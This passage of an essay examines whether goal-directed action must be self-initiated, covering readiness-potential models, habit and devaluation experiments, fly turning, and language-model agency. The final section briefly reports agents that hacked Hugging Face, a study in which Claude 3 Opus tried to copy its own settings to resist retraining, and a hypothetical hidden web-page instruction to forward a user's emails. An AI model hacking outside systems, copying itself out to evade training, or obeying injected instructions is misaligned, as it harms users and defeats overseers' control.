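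This model can also explain the click experiment, since someone whose activity has climbed nearly to the threshold will respond quickly. That would suggest that fast responses come late in the wait, but Schurger and colleagues found no such tendency. Their finding is only weak evidence against an early decision, because the experiment had just 13 volunteers and trials with a fast climb would often have ended before a late click could interrupt them.

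Researchers have taken recordings from rats as support for the threshold model. In a 2014 study by Murakami and colleagues, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one, and activity in some nerve cells predicted how long a rat would wait. But Bogler and colleagues note that most of this predictive activity came around or before the start of the trial, not as the rat was about to give up. The activity might reflect how soon the rat expected the reward rather than a decision about when to leave.

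*Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity rises slowly in several brain regions, including sensory and motor areas, some seconds before self-initiated movements. This makes it less likely that the whole process begins in one place. But imaging researchers who look back from a movement select their data in the same way as researchers who average scalp recordings, so brain imaging doesn't settle the question either.

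Bogler and colleagues also think that most summaries understate the role of the constant push. In their simulations with the published values, the push had contributed 0.7 on average by the time the model crossed the threshold, while the noise had contributed 0. That zero is less informative than it looks, because the model defines the noise to average zero. The push provides most of the steady drive towards the threshold, but the noise accounts for all the variation in when the model crosses it. Without any push, the model could reproduce the shape of the readiness potential but not how long people wait.

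Whether noise is necessary for a movement also depends on the version of the model. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the original noise with noise that is correlated over time, as it is in real brains. Bogler and colleagues point out that in this version I is 0.1 and k is 0.6, so without noise x would settle at about 0.167. That is above the threshold of 0.1256, so the push alone would be enough to cause the movement, and noise would only make it earlier or later.

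A better test would be to follow the relevant nerve cells on single trials and see how early they predict the movement. In the 2012 model, a chance rise in activity mostly leaks away. After 5 seconds,

e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent, of it remains. Activity at the start of a long wait should therefore tell us very little about when the wait will end. If the decision is early, the starting level and speed should tell us nearly everything. Researchers could also give the cells a brief electrical nudge early in the wait. The effect should fade within seconds if activity leaks away, but persist until the movement if it climbs in a straight line.

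### Less variation before a free choice

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, examined both the average of the recordings and how much they varied from trial to trial. They also gave volunteers a reason to act when they did. Each volunteer watched randomly moving dots and waited for them all to start moving left or right. A correct answer earned 2 pence, but the wait was unpredictable and could last up to a minute. Volunteers could skip the wait by pressing two keys at once, which earned 1 penny. Since the experiment lasted an hour, it made sense to skip some of the long waits.

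In other blocks, volunteers skipped only when a cross on the screen turned red. Khalighinejad and colleagues timed the colour change to match the volunteers' own earlier skips, so the average wait was similar, at 7.3 seconds for free skips and 7.6 for cued ones. On average, the 22 volunteers whose data they analysed made just over 100 skips of each kind.

A readiness potential preceded free skips but not cued ones. Recordings also became more alike from about 1.5 seconds before free skips. Part of this was an artefact, because the researchers set every recording to zero at the moment of the press, which forces the variation to vanish there. But they treated both kinds of skip in the same way, and the variation fell more before the free ones. The two kinds of block showed no such difference before the dots moved, so it didn't come from a general difference in how volunteers approached the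 blocks.

The original model could account for this only with an extra assumption. In simulations, trials became more alike if the push or the leak was stronger, or if the noise decreased as the movement approached. When Khalighinejad and colleagues fitted the model to the average recordings, the push and the leak were both weaker before free skips, which should have made trials vary more. Only the noise changed in a way that would make trials more alike. Its size, c, fell by an average of 0.03 before free skips and rose by 0.02 before cued ones.

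The model's fit to the cued trials is somewhat artificial. The red cross triggered the press in those trials, after an average of 0.7 seconds, so the model may match the shape of the recordings without describing how the movement came about. But other measurements support the main finding. Variation within single trials also decreased before free skips and increased before cued ones. The power of beta waves, a brain rhythm that typically weakens as people prepare to move, fell by 9.3 per cent before free skips but only 0.6 per cent before cued ones.

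These results suggest that some preparation begins more than a second before a free movement, even if fluctuations help determine exactly when the movement occurs. Khalighinejad and colleagues leave open whether this preparation causes the conscious decision to act or results from it. They also looked only at periods that ended in a press, so similar changes might sometimes occur without one. They think this is unlikely because they saw no sign of partial drops in beta power earlier in the wait.

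### Sudden release

Other experiments look for the point at which a person can no longer cancel a movement. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), volunteers pressed a button with one foot whenever they liked. A computer trained to recognise each volunteer's readiness potential turned on a stop light when it detected one. Volunteers could often cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, but not if the light came on less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started.

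The start of the readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving. However, it takes time to see a light and act on it, so a light that comes on 200 milliseconds before the movement may be too late even if the brain could still have stopped the movement for much of that time. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that discusses the experiment, adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial.

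People can even stop a movement after their muscles have begun to produce it. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes a task in which volunteers sometimes had to cancel a response. Electrical activity in the muscles increases on some trials in which people stop successfully, and they move only if it passes a certain level. The experiment found a similar threshold in the force that volunteers applied to the sensors. A movement may become harder to stop at several points before it becomes impossible to stop.

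A loud sound can abruptly release a movement that a person has already prepared. In a standard experiment, a volunteer prepares a movement, such as a quick flick of the wrist, and waits for a signal to make it. If a startlingly loud sound accompanies the signal, she often makes the movement much sooner than usual, with much the same pattern of muscle activity. Researchers disagree about whether the sound bypasses the usual route through the cortex or just makes it faster. Either way, a movement can be prepared in detail before a trigger releases it.

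In animals, a fixed action pattern is a stereotyped sequence of movements that a particular stimulus triggers and that tends to run to completion. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described a classic example in the 1930s. When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and draws it back with her bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest, but she stops making the small sideways movements that had kept the egg on course. The drawing movement can therefore continue once it has been triggered, while the sideways movements depend on guidance throughout. Biologists later found that such patterns vary more than the word "fixed" suggests.

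A sudden release can follow a gradual build-up. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* models spontaneous movement as something like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for rest and one for activity. Small random pushes move the ball up the side of the rest valley. It usually rolls back, but if it gets over the ridge, even after a slow climb, it rolls into the other valley and the animal starts moving.

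The beginning of an action could therefore mean at least two things. It could be the moment activity crosses the threshold, which is fairly definite, although the crossing happens only because activity was already high. It could also be whatever made the crossing likely, which we may have to trace back through several seconds of activity to the moment the volunteer agreed to take part. Anyone who claims that an action must be internally initiated needs to specify which beginning they mean.

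### Who starts an action that noise times

If Schurger and colleagues are right, a random fluctuation determines when a volunteer presses the button. The press would still be internally initiated on the stimulus-independence reading, though this would be in doubt if the fluctuations followed faint sounds or flickers she hadn't noticed.

The agent-as-source reading is harder to apply. Bonicalzi and Haggard ask what a conscious decision to move now could contribute if the threshold is crossed at a random time. Helen Steward holds that agents settle what happens, so she would presumably want the volunteer to settle when she moves, and a fluctuation doesn't seem to be the volunteer's doing. But the volunteer's agreement to take part may be the structuring cause of the press, like the driver's resolution to brake at yellow lights. She can also usually still hold back as she approaches the threshold.

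Suppose she tosses a coin every second and presses when it lands heads. The coin determines when she presses, but she presses on purpose, and she decided to follow the coin. If a fluctuation in her brain replaced the coin, the trigger would be inside her, but it is hard to see why this would make the press any more her own. On this view, the randomly timed press is her action in both cases because she chose the task and can refuse to go on with it.

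This conclusion depends partly on what the noise is. In the model, noise is whatever the other terms leave out. Bogler and colleagues point out that it might be random in itself or only seem random because we don't know its causes. Those causes might include the volunteer's boredom or a passing thought that she has waited long enough. If so, some of what we call noise would be her own contribution to the timing.

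An experiment could help show how far an agent's goals regulate the build-up to an action. In the dots task, researchers could sometimes tell volunteers early in a wait that skipping would now earn more, without telling them when to skip. If the volunteers' goals regulate the build-up, this news should change the push, the threshold or the noise, and volunteers should skip sooner over the following seconds. If the build-up continued unchanged and volunteers could only veto its results, the case for saying that it happens to them would be stronger.

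Even with a clear result, the exact moment of an action would still depend on chance. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. She intends to drink it, so she will eventually reach for it, but a fluctuation may determine whether she does so now or half a second later. A philosopher who requires her to choose the exact moment will say that she didn't fully initiate the action. But she would have little to gain from choosing it, since the coffee would be just as good half a second later.

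## Whether self-starting and goal-directedness come apart in behaviour

If noise in the brain determines when a woman reaches for her coffee, she is still reaching to get the coffee. This suggests that a movement's trigger and its goal can vary independently. Experimenters can test this by adding or removing a cue, and by spoiling the outcome of a behaviour to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Elicited and emitted behaviour

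In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), the psychologist B. F. Skinner made an early attempt to define a class of behaviour by the absence of a stimulus. He called behaviour "elicited" when a particular stimulus produces it, as food in a dog's mouth produces saliva, and "emitted" when an observer can find no stimulus that accounts for it, as when a rat in a new box first presses the lever. He also called emitted behaviour "operant" because it operates on the animal's surroundings, and its consequences make it more or less frequent. Skinner distrusted explanations that appealed to purposes, but his operant class covers much of what other people call purposive, and in *About Behaviorism* (1974) he described operant behaviour as the field of purpose and intention.

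This definition runs into trouble because cues come to control emitted behaviour too. Dretske's rat learned to press its lever when a lamp came on. Skinner held that the lamp sets the occasion for the press without eliciting it, since the rat presses because food has followed earlier presses in the same conditions. This distinction is fair, but it separates the lever press from the saliva by what follows each of them rather than by whether a stimulus came first.

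Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, calls behaviour an action if nobody can find a stimulus that elicits it, or if its timing or strength varies so much that it makes little sense to call it a response. Bonicalzi and Haggard object in *From Freedom From to Freedom To* that such definitions leave goal-directedness underspecified.

It seems better to ask separately whether an outside cue set off a behaviour and whether the behaviour would change if its outcome changed. Researchers have studied a case of each of the four combinations of answers.

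| | Changes with the outcome | Doesn't change with the outcome, or has no evident goal |
|---|---|---|
| A cue sets it off | Someone who planned to take a pill when the kettle boils takes it | Someone in a hurry presses the key she has practised for a picture, though it is now the wrong key |
| No cue sets it off | A rat with moderate training presses a lever for food | A fly in a blank white drum turns left and right |

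### If-then plans

Someone who wants to take her medicine regularly can intend to do so, or she can plan, "If the kettle boils, I will take my pill." Psychologists call the second an implementation intention. They describe the planner as letting the cue start the act, so that she no longer has to remember the pill or decide when to take it.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 independent tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants. The plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If results in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of people without a plan.

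*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a later meta-analysis, covers 642 tests. The effect sizes range from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, so by the same calculation the average planner did better than 61 to 75 per cent of non-planners. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

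These studies measure changes in what people think, feel and do. They are good evidence that linking an act to a cue can serve a goal, but they don't directly test whether the act still depends on the goal when the cue arrives. The finding about motivation suggests that it does, although motivated people may simply plan more carefully. Everyday experience suggests the same. If a doctor tells the woman that she no longer needs the pills, she may glance at the packet when the kettle boils, but she probably won't take one.

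### Rats that no longer want the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) used outcome devaluation to test directly whether rats press a lever for the sake of the food it brings.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, by injecting them with lithium chloride, until they ate much less of it. Other rats learned to dislike the free food.
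3. All the rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.
4. Rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free food.

The third step matters because a rat that still received the food might learn during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. The free food rules out the possibility that illness made rats less active.

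Devaluation is a stricter test of goal-directedness than moving the target and watching for a correction. A homing torpedo turns when its target ship turns, but it wouldn't slow down if its own side captured the ship. So behaviour that fails the devaluation test may still be directed at an outcome in a weaker sense. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes, for example, still adjusts its paw to reach the lever.

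Rats do keep pressing a lever after extensive training. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a link between the surroundings and the movement until seeing the box and lever is enough to produce a press. Psychologists call such a press a habit. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can affect habits and goal-directed presses separately.

However, the overtrained rat is a less clear example of cued behaviour than it seems. The lever was always present, before and after the extra training, and no particular event cued the rat to press it. Part of researchers' evidence that the surroundings trigger the habit is that devaluing the food no longer affects it, so the same rat can't be independent evidence that a cue and insensitivity to the outcome go together. A clearer example would have a cue that appears at a definite moment.

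### Habits in people

Researchers often include such a cue in experiments on people, but they have had trouble producing habits. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. The volunteers then ate one snack until they had had enough. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

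Others have struggled to repeat this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe five failed attempts to produce stronger habits through longer training, two of them with the snack task. In another, 74 students used foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist would get no more shocks. The students with more training did not show stronger habits.

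Two other teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training with snacks. But most of their participants barely changed their pressing after the snack lost its appeal, even after only one day of training, so both teams suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the less surprising explanation that a participant who is full may still want the snack for later, or may press because she thinks a high score is the point of the experiment.

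They replaced the snacks with money, and after training they turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of the 107 students they analysed, 71 clearly adjusted. The proportion was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Students who adjusted less also tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two rewards. The correlation was modest (0.32), so a failed devaluation probably doesn't explain every failure to adjust. But the correlation is a good reason to check what someone wants before concluding that she no longer acts for a goal.

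The other standard test makes a response prevent a reward that it used to produce. Someone acting from habit should keep responding anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test also fails to show habits forming with training.

Stronger evidence comes from limiting the time people have to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which volunteers learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the stimuli. When people had very little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often than the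 other group did. When they had more than 0.6 seconds, the groups did not differ.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared this kind of test with devaluation. Each volunteer did 1,440 training trials over six days, choosing between two responses to pictures of buildings. For 28 volunteers, the experimenters then switched the correct response to two of the pictures. The other 29 learned that one of two types of reward had lost its value, and that they should stop responding to the pictures that led to it. In both groups, a tone signalled when to respond, and the picture appeared 0.2 to 1.4 seconds before the response was due.

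Rafei and colleagues scored habits on a scale where 0 means that responses fit the new situation perfectly. In the group with switched responses, the score fell from 0.50 at the shortest preparation times to about 0.10 at the longest, but in the devaluation group it fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Even with the least time to prepare, the devaluation group held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have. Some of their mistakes may also have come from forgetting which pictures led to which reward, since they got 93 per cent of these pairings right on the first day but only 79 per cent before a refresher on the last day.

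The switched responses are therefore the clearest human example of a cue setting off behaviour that goes against the person's current goal. But given another half a second, the same person, with no more practice, usually responds correctly to the same picture. The cue sets off her response in both cases, but the extra time allows her goal to affect it.

### Flies with nothing to look at

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied behaviour without a cue in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*. They glued fruit flies to copper hooks and attached the hooks to a meter that measured how hard the flies tried to turn. Each fly flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside a small drum lit from behind. There were three groups of 13 flies.

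The first group saw only plain white walls, and its attempts to turn changed nothing. The second group saw a single black stripe, and the third an even pattern of dashes. For these two groups, a computer rotated the drum against each attempted turn, so the flies could steer. Maye and colleagues recorded the sharp bursts of turning force that correspond to rapid turns in free flight, and measured the time between bursts.

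The flies surrounded by blank walls kept turning throughout. Maye and colleagues tested whether random noise could explain this by comparing the intervals between turns with intervals generated by increasingly complicated random processes.

| Random process | How it times the turns | How the flies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | A turn is equally likely at every moment | Their intervals depart further from ideal randomness, and more of them are long |
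| Cox process | The chance of a turn itself varies at random | The order of their intervals matters |
| Branched Poisson process | Several random processes form a chain, and each sets the rate of the next | Their intervals have stronger links over long stretches |

Long intervals are the easiest difference to picture. Suppose a Poisson process produces one turn per second on average. An interval of 10 seconds is then e⁵, or about 150, times rarer than one of 5 seconds. The flies' intervals followed a different pattern, in which the number of intervals of length t falls roughly as

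t^(−μ)

In the group with dashes, μ was close to 2, so an interval twice as long was only about four times as rare.

A Cox process can produce a similar mix of short and long intervals. To exclude it, Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's intervals, which keeps the mix but destroys the order. The shuffled sequences were unlikely to match the originals on a measure of structure, so later intervals must have depended in some way on earlier ones. This test would also exclude the noise-and-threshold model of human button presses if the model started afresh after every movement, because its intervals would then be independent.

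The branched process does have a memory. If intervals are unrelated, the typical fluctuation in the total of n of them grows as

n^α, with α = ½

so four times as many intervals fluctuate only twice as much. In all three groups of flies, α differed clearly from ½. A branched process with a nonlinear rule connecting its stages also differed from ½, but by less than the flies with blank walls whose data it was meant to fit.

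Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each recording to predict the rest. Models that gave more weight to past moments resembling the present one predicted better than a single linear rule. The improvement was small for the intervals and larger for the raw turning force. They conclude that the flies' brains contain an "initiator", which produces turns by largely deterministic rules but is so unstable that nobody could predict exactly what it will do next. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applies other measures to the experiment and also reports low randomness.

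There is strong evidence against plain noise but weaker evidence for this particular initiator. Maye and colleagues built a simulated agent from three connected nonlinear generators. It showed the nonlinear pattern only when they made it unstable, and then its turns no longer looked like a fly's. They showed that nonlinear parts aren't enough, but they didn't find a model that reproduces flies' behaviour.

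Instability also complicates the claim that the turns begin inside the fly. An unstable system magnifies tiny differences, whether they arise inside or outside it. Maye and colleagues did not control sounds, for example. They say that any sounds were unrelated to what the flies did, but a faint sound might tip an unstable brain towards a turn without leaving an obvious correlation. The fly's brain would still account for most of the turn, since the same sound at another moment would have no effect, but it is harder to be sure that no outside event set the turn off.

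In more normal surroundings, flies often react to what they see. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) found that a single feature of what a freely flying fruit fly saw was enough to explain 93 per cent of its decisions to turn. The two results are compatible, because a fly can turn without a visual cue and still mostly follow visual cues when it has them.

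### What the variation might be for

A single turn in a blank drum has no evident goal, but Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly experiment, argues that varying behaviour is useful to animals, partly because predators exploit predictable prey. When a fish senses a sudden change in pressure on one side, it bends into a C shape and darts the other way. The tentacled snake makes such a disturbance with a rear part of its body so that the fish darts into its mouth. But cockroaches flee from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next, so a predator can't predict where to wait for them.

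The other reason is exploration. In one experiment that Brembs describes, a heat beam comes on whenever a tethered fly turns left and goes off when it turns right. The fly has to try turning to find out that its turns control the heat. With training, it stops turning left. People and most animals also vary their behaviour more in unfamiliar situations. The flies with nothing to look at mixed short and long intervals, and Maye and colleagues point out that mathematicians have shown a similar mix to be efficient for finding things that are rare and randomly scattered. The flies may well have been looking for a way out.

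If so, the turns serve a goal as part of a search even though no single turn is aimed at anything, much like a bacterium's random tumbles. This claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and the evidence for them differs. The weaker one is that flies turn as they do because variable turning helped their ancestors survive. That would give the behaviour a function, but this isn't enough to make it goal-directed, since a flower's colour has a function too. The stronger one is that a fly adjusts how it searches in response to what the search brings. The heat experiment supports this for flies that can affect their surroundings. In the blank drum, no turn had any effect, so the fly had no outcome to respond to. One could test the stronger version by feeding some flies beforehand, or by letting them find food after certain patterns of turns, and seeing whether their turning changes.

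*Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* reports that male flies raised with spiders varied more in their tendency to turn left or right than those raised without them (0.11 compared with 0.08 on a standard measure of spread). This seems to be variation between flies rather than within one fly's behaviour. A group in which some flies prefer left and others prefer right may be harder to hunt, but that doesn't mean any one fly is exploring more.

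### What the table settles

Critics of the view that goal-directed behaviour must start from within take cases like these to show that self-starting and goal-directedness are independent. But only the top left cell, where a cue sets off behaviour that still depends on its outcome, is a counterexample to that view. Someone who holds it can accept that flies sometimes turn spontaneously for no purpose, because she claims only that an uncued start is necessary for goal-directed behaviour. She can also accept the goal-directed rat and the hurried key press.

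Finding examples for all four cells also doesn't show that the two properties are unrelated. If we sorted 100 kinds of behaviour, we might find 45 that were uncued and sensitive to their outcome, 45 that were cued and insensitive, and 5 in each of the other two cells. We could then guess one property from the other and be right 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has made such a count. According to habit theory, practice makes behaviour depend more on cues and less on outcomes, so we would expect some connection.

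The rows are also less definite than they look. Brembs describes experiments in which the same electrical pulse makes a leech's isolated nervous system produce sometimes swimming movements and sometimes crawling movements. The pulse determines when the movement starts but not which movement it is. A behaviour in any row may also have its immediate cause inside the animal, as it does in all four of these cases. The table therefore tests only whether behaviours are independent of a stimulus, not whether they are produced inside the animal.

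### When the planner started

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the woman with the pill started to act when she made her plan, which is the structuring cause of what she does, like the driver's resolution to brake at yellow lights. Psychologists who study these plans similarly trace the automatic start back to an act of will.

But this reply changes the requirement. Something outside the agent may now set off the behaviour at that moment, as long as the behaviour goes back to something the agent did. And that earlier event often has a cue too. In a typical experiment on if-then plans, people make the plan because a researcher asks them to. A defender could say that the plan is still the woman's own because she adopted it for her health. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on her goals being the source of the plan, not on the absence of a cue.

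An experiment could test whether responding to a cue is goal-directed only if the agent first decided to respond that way to serve a goal. Suppose one group of people plans to press a key when a light comes on, to earn money, while another group gradually learns to do the same through training, without ever deciding to. Once both groups respond equally reliably, the experimenter makes the reward worthless shortly before the light comes on. If only the planners stop, that is good evidence that the earlier decision matters. If both groups stop just as readily, the decision seems unnecessary for goal-directedness, though it may still help people get started.

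The same experiment would show whether the plan has become rigid. If a planner presses for a worthless reward, her action began with her own decision but no longer depends on its goal. Her case would then belong with the hurried key presses in the top right cell, despite her earlier decision.

Trained animals allow a further test, since a rat presumably doesn't make if-then plans. Suppose a rat learned to press a lever for food only when a lamp was on, and then pressed less under the lamp once it disliked the food. Its behaviour would be cued and goal-directed, and the defender couldn't trace it to an earlier plan. She could still point out that the rat learned what the lever does by pressing it before any cue prompted it to. Brembs's argument helps her most here, because if animals can learn what their movements achieve only by trying them out unprompted, all their goal-directed behaviour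 would have some self-started behaviour in its past.

People can probably learn what an action does without first performing it unprompted, but whether animals can is an open question. The experimenters told the students who avoided shocks what the pedals did, so the students didn't have to discover it. To test this in rats, an experimenter could move a rat's paw onto the lever from the start, so that it could learn what the lever does before ever pressing it unprompted. If devaluing the food then reduced its presses, even the weaker claim about the past would be in doubt, at least for that movement. If rats could learn only from presses they had made themselves, that would be evidence that self-starting is necessary for learning to pursue a goal, though not for each action that pursues one.

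## AI systems that act only when prompted

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain how to press a lever without ever having pressed one. It learns what actions achieve mainly from text written by people, so it doesn't need to have made unprompted attempts of its own. In its basic form, it produces text only when someone sends it a prompt, and then it stops. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) calls models passive for this reason but says that agents have a degree of autonomy. If goal-directed behaviour must start from within, language models would seem not to qualify, because they wait for a prompt.

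### Three conditions applied to a language model

In *Transforming Agency* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply a 2009 definition of agency that Barandiaran helped write, which requires individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Their standard example is GPT-3, a model from 2020.

1. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers.
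2. The numbers go through 96 blocks of calculation. Training has already fixed the settings of these blocks, and using the model doesn't change them.
3. The result is a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities.
4. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that means "stop" or reaches a maximum length.

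Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model isn't an individual, because people build it and keep it running, and its own activity has no effect on it. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text that passes through the model, the fixed calculations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever text it handles.

The model also lacks norms of its own. During training, engineers choose the error score that determines how its settings change, and nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but never does so otherwise. This evidence is weaker now because newer models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves partway through an answer.

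They think the model fails the third condition, interactional asymmetry, only in part. In their image, a prompt pushes the model, which then rolls downhill towards an output. But step 4 feeds each output back in, so the model also reshapes the slope as it rolls. Suppose a prompt of 50 tokens leads to an answer of 5,000. By the end, the model's own output makes up

5,000 / 5,050 ≈ 99%

of the text it is working from. That doesn't give it 99 per cent of the control, because two words in the prompt, such as "in French", can affect every sentence of the answer. But the surroundings no longer supply all the input.

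Engineers extend this loop by building software around a model. Barandiaran and Almendros describe programs that store notes for a model, have it write plans and check its own work, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let several models work together. They accept that such programs can make a model less reactive. They say these systems may already count as "autonomous agents" if the term just means systems that efficiently complete a series of tasks by themselves. But they deny that these are agents in the fuller sense, because the systems still lack an identity and norms of their own.

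That denial would hold even if a model ran continuously without a prompt, because engineers would still have set its standards. Their argument therefore depends little on whether a model waits for a prompt.

### Whether a model has an internal state

They call models reactive partly because, they say, a model has no internal state. If so, the same input always leads to the same range of outputs, and any other difference in what the model does must come from outside the model.

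Nothing from one conversation stays in the model itself for the next. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. Unless the chatbot writes the number down, perhaps in hidden notes, there may be no particular number for its later answers to match.

The claim is less clear during a conversation. As the model works through a text, it calculates intermediate values, and later steps draw on earlier ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, follows other philosophers in holding that these values carry beliefs and intentions forward through a chat session. On this view, the thing that persists is the session, not the stored program. But anyone with the text and the model's settings could recalculate these values, so they have no effect beyond that of the text.

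Stored notes can lead two copies of a model to act differently on the same request. If both are asked to book a meeting room, and one has a note from yesterday that the booking page was broken, that copy may phone the front desk while the other tries the page. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain his agency. This comparison seems to count against them, because if notes can restore Leonard's agency, then keeping a model's memory in a file is no reason by itself to deny agency to the model and its file together. They could answer that Leonard, unlike the model, cares how things turn out. But that answer is about norms, and it would apply equally to a model that stored everything inside itself.

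Whether the file is "internal" depends, as with the reinforcement-learning program and its random-number generator, on where one draws the agent's boundary.

### What a prompt leaves open

Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a prompt sends the model down a fixed path, though one that involves chance. This is a fair description of a model that answers in one go. For a model with tools, the text grows like this:

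next text = text so far + model's output + result from the tool

If someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, the agent might start with a speed test. Its next step will depend on whether the test points to a huge image or an overloaded database, which the prompt doesn't specify. The request is the triggering cause of the whole run, while the model's training and the tools that engineers gave it are structuring causes. An outside start need not fix what a system pursues. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concerns agents that OpenAI had started in a test in July 2026 and that went on to hack an outside company, Hugging Face.

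However, the agent's surroundings, rather than the agent itself, may settle what the prompt leaves open. Suppose the agent opens a web page with a hidden line telling it to forward its user's emails to a stranger. If it obeys, its surroundings have settled what it does, much as seeing a pair of glasses can lead a patient with utilization behaviour to put them on. If it takes the line as a sign that the page is unsafe and keeps looking for the fault in the website, it has a better claim to be the source of what it does, even though someone else's prompt started the run in both cases.

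### Starting and responding to reasons

Sekatskaya lists five features of a digital agent: self-preservation, action initiation, psychological continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons and a stable personality. She grants that most public language models lack action initiation, but thinks this is only because engineers designed them to answer requests. She says engineers are now removing this limit by connecting models to systems that monitor their surroundings and plan over many steps. Her examples include financial markets and military networks.

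Sekatskaya also argues that starting an action and responding to reasons are separate abilities, and that neither is part of the concept of the other. She attributes their connection in animals to evolution. Every animal that can plan can also start to act, because animals needed to find food and avoid predators long before any of them could think complex thoughts. A language model can weigh reasons in detail, but it acts only when prompted.

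Her standard for responding to reasons is low. The agent need only be able to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and act on it, in at least one alternative situation. Her example is judging a friend's mediocre novel, which requires a compromise between honesty and kindness. A chatbot faces similar conflicts, and its answer can change with what the novelist wants to know.

Barandiaran and Almendros would probably say that such answers only have the form of purposeful behaviour, which the model learned from human writing. Sekatskaya, a functionalist, identifies mental states by the roles they play, so she counts a state that plays the role of a reason as a reason. They disagree about what makes a reason the system's own, and giving the chatbot a way to start conversations wouldn't settle that.

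Her claim about engineering also raises a problem for the view that self-starting matters a great deal. A few lines of code could run a model from time to time without a user, but that would not bring the model any closer to being an agent, just as adding a random timer to a guided missile would not bring the missile any closer.

Sekatskaya describes some behaviour of existing models as "unprompted". In one experimental setting she cites, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own settings to another computer 35 to 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.5 per cent of the time when it had no information about a new training objective. Researchers prompted the model and gave it the opportunity in both conditions, so "unprompted" can only mean that nobody asked for this particular behaviour. The difference in rates is some evidence that the attempts depended on what the model had read about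 its future training. It is weaker evidence of a lasting wish to survive, since the model may have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

She then argues that people should treat systems with enough of these features as parties to a social contract, rather than rely only on controlling them. These features include action initiation, although by her own argument a system could respond to reasons without it.

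### When waiting is evidence

Waiting for a prompt doesn't show that a system has no goal once the prompt arrives. Someone who plays chess by post moves only when a card arrives from her opponent, but she may be trying to win throughout the game. Similarly, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a being with norms of its own could still accept commands and adopt outside norms as its own.

Silence is better evidence about an agent's goals when the agent regularly gets a chance to act. If a correspondence chess player left a card unanswered on her desk for a month, we would begin to doubt that she cared about the game, because she could have replied at any time. A basic chatbot can't do anything between prompts, because its software doesn't run the model then. Its silence is therefore no more evidence about its goals than a person's silence under anaesthetic is about hers.

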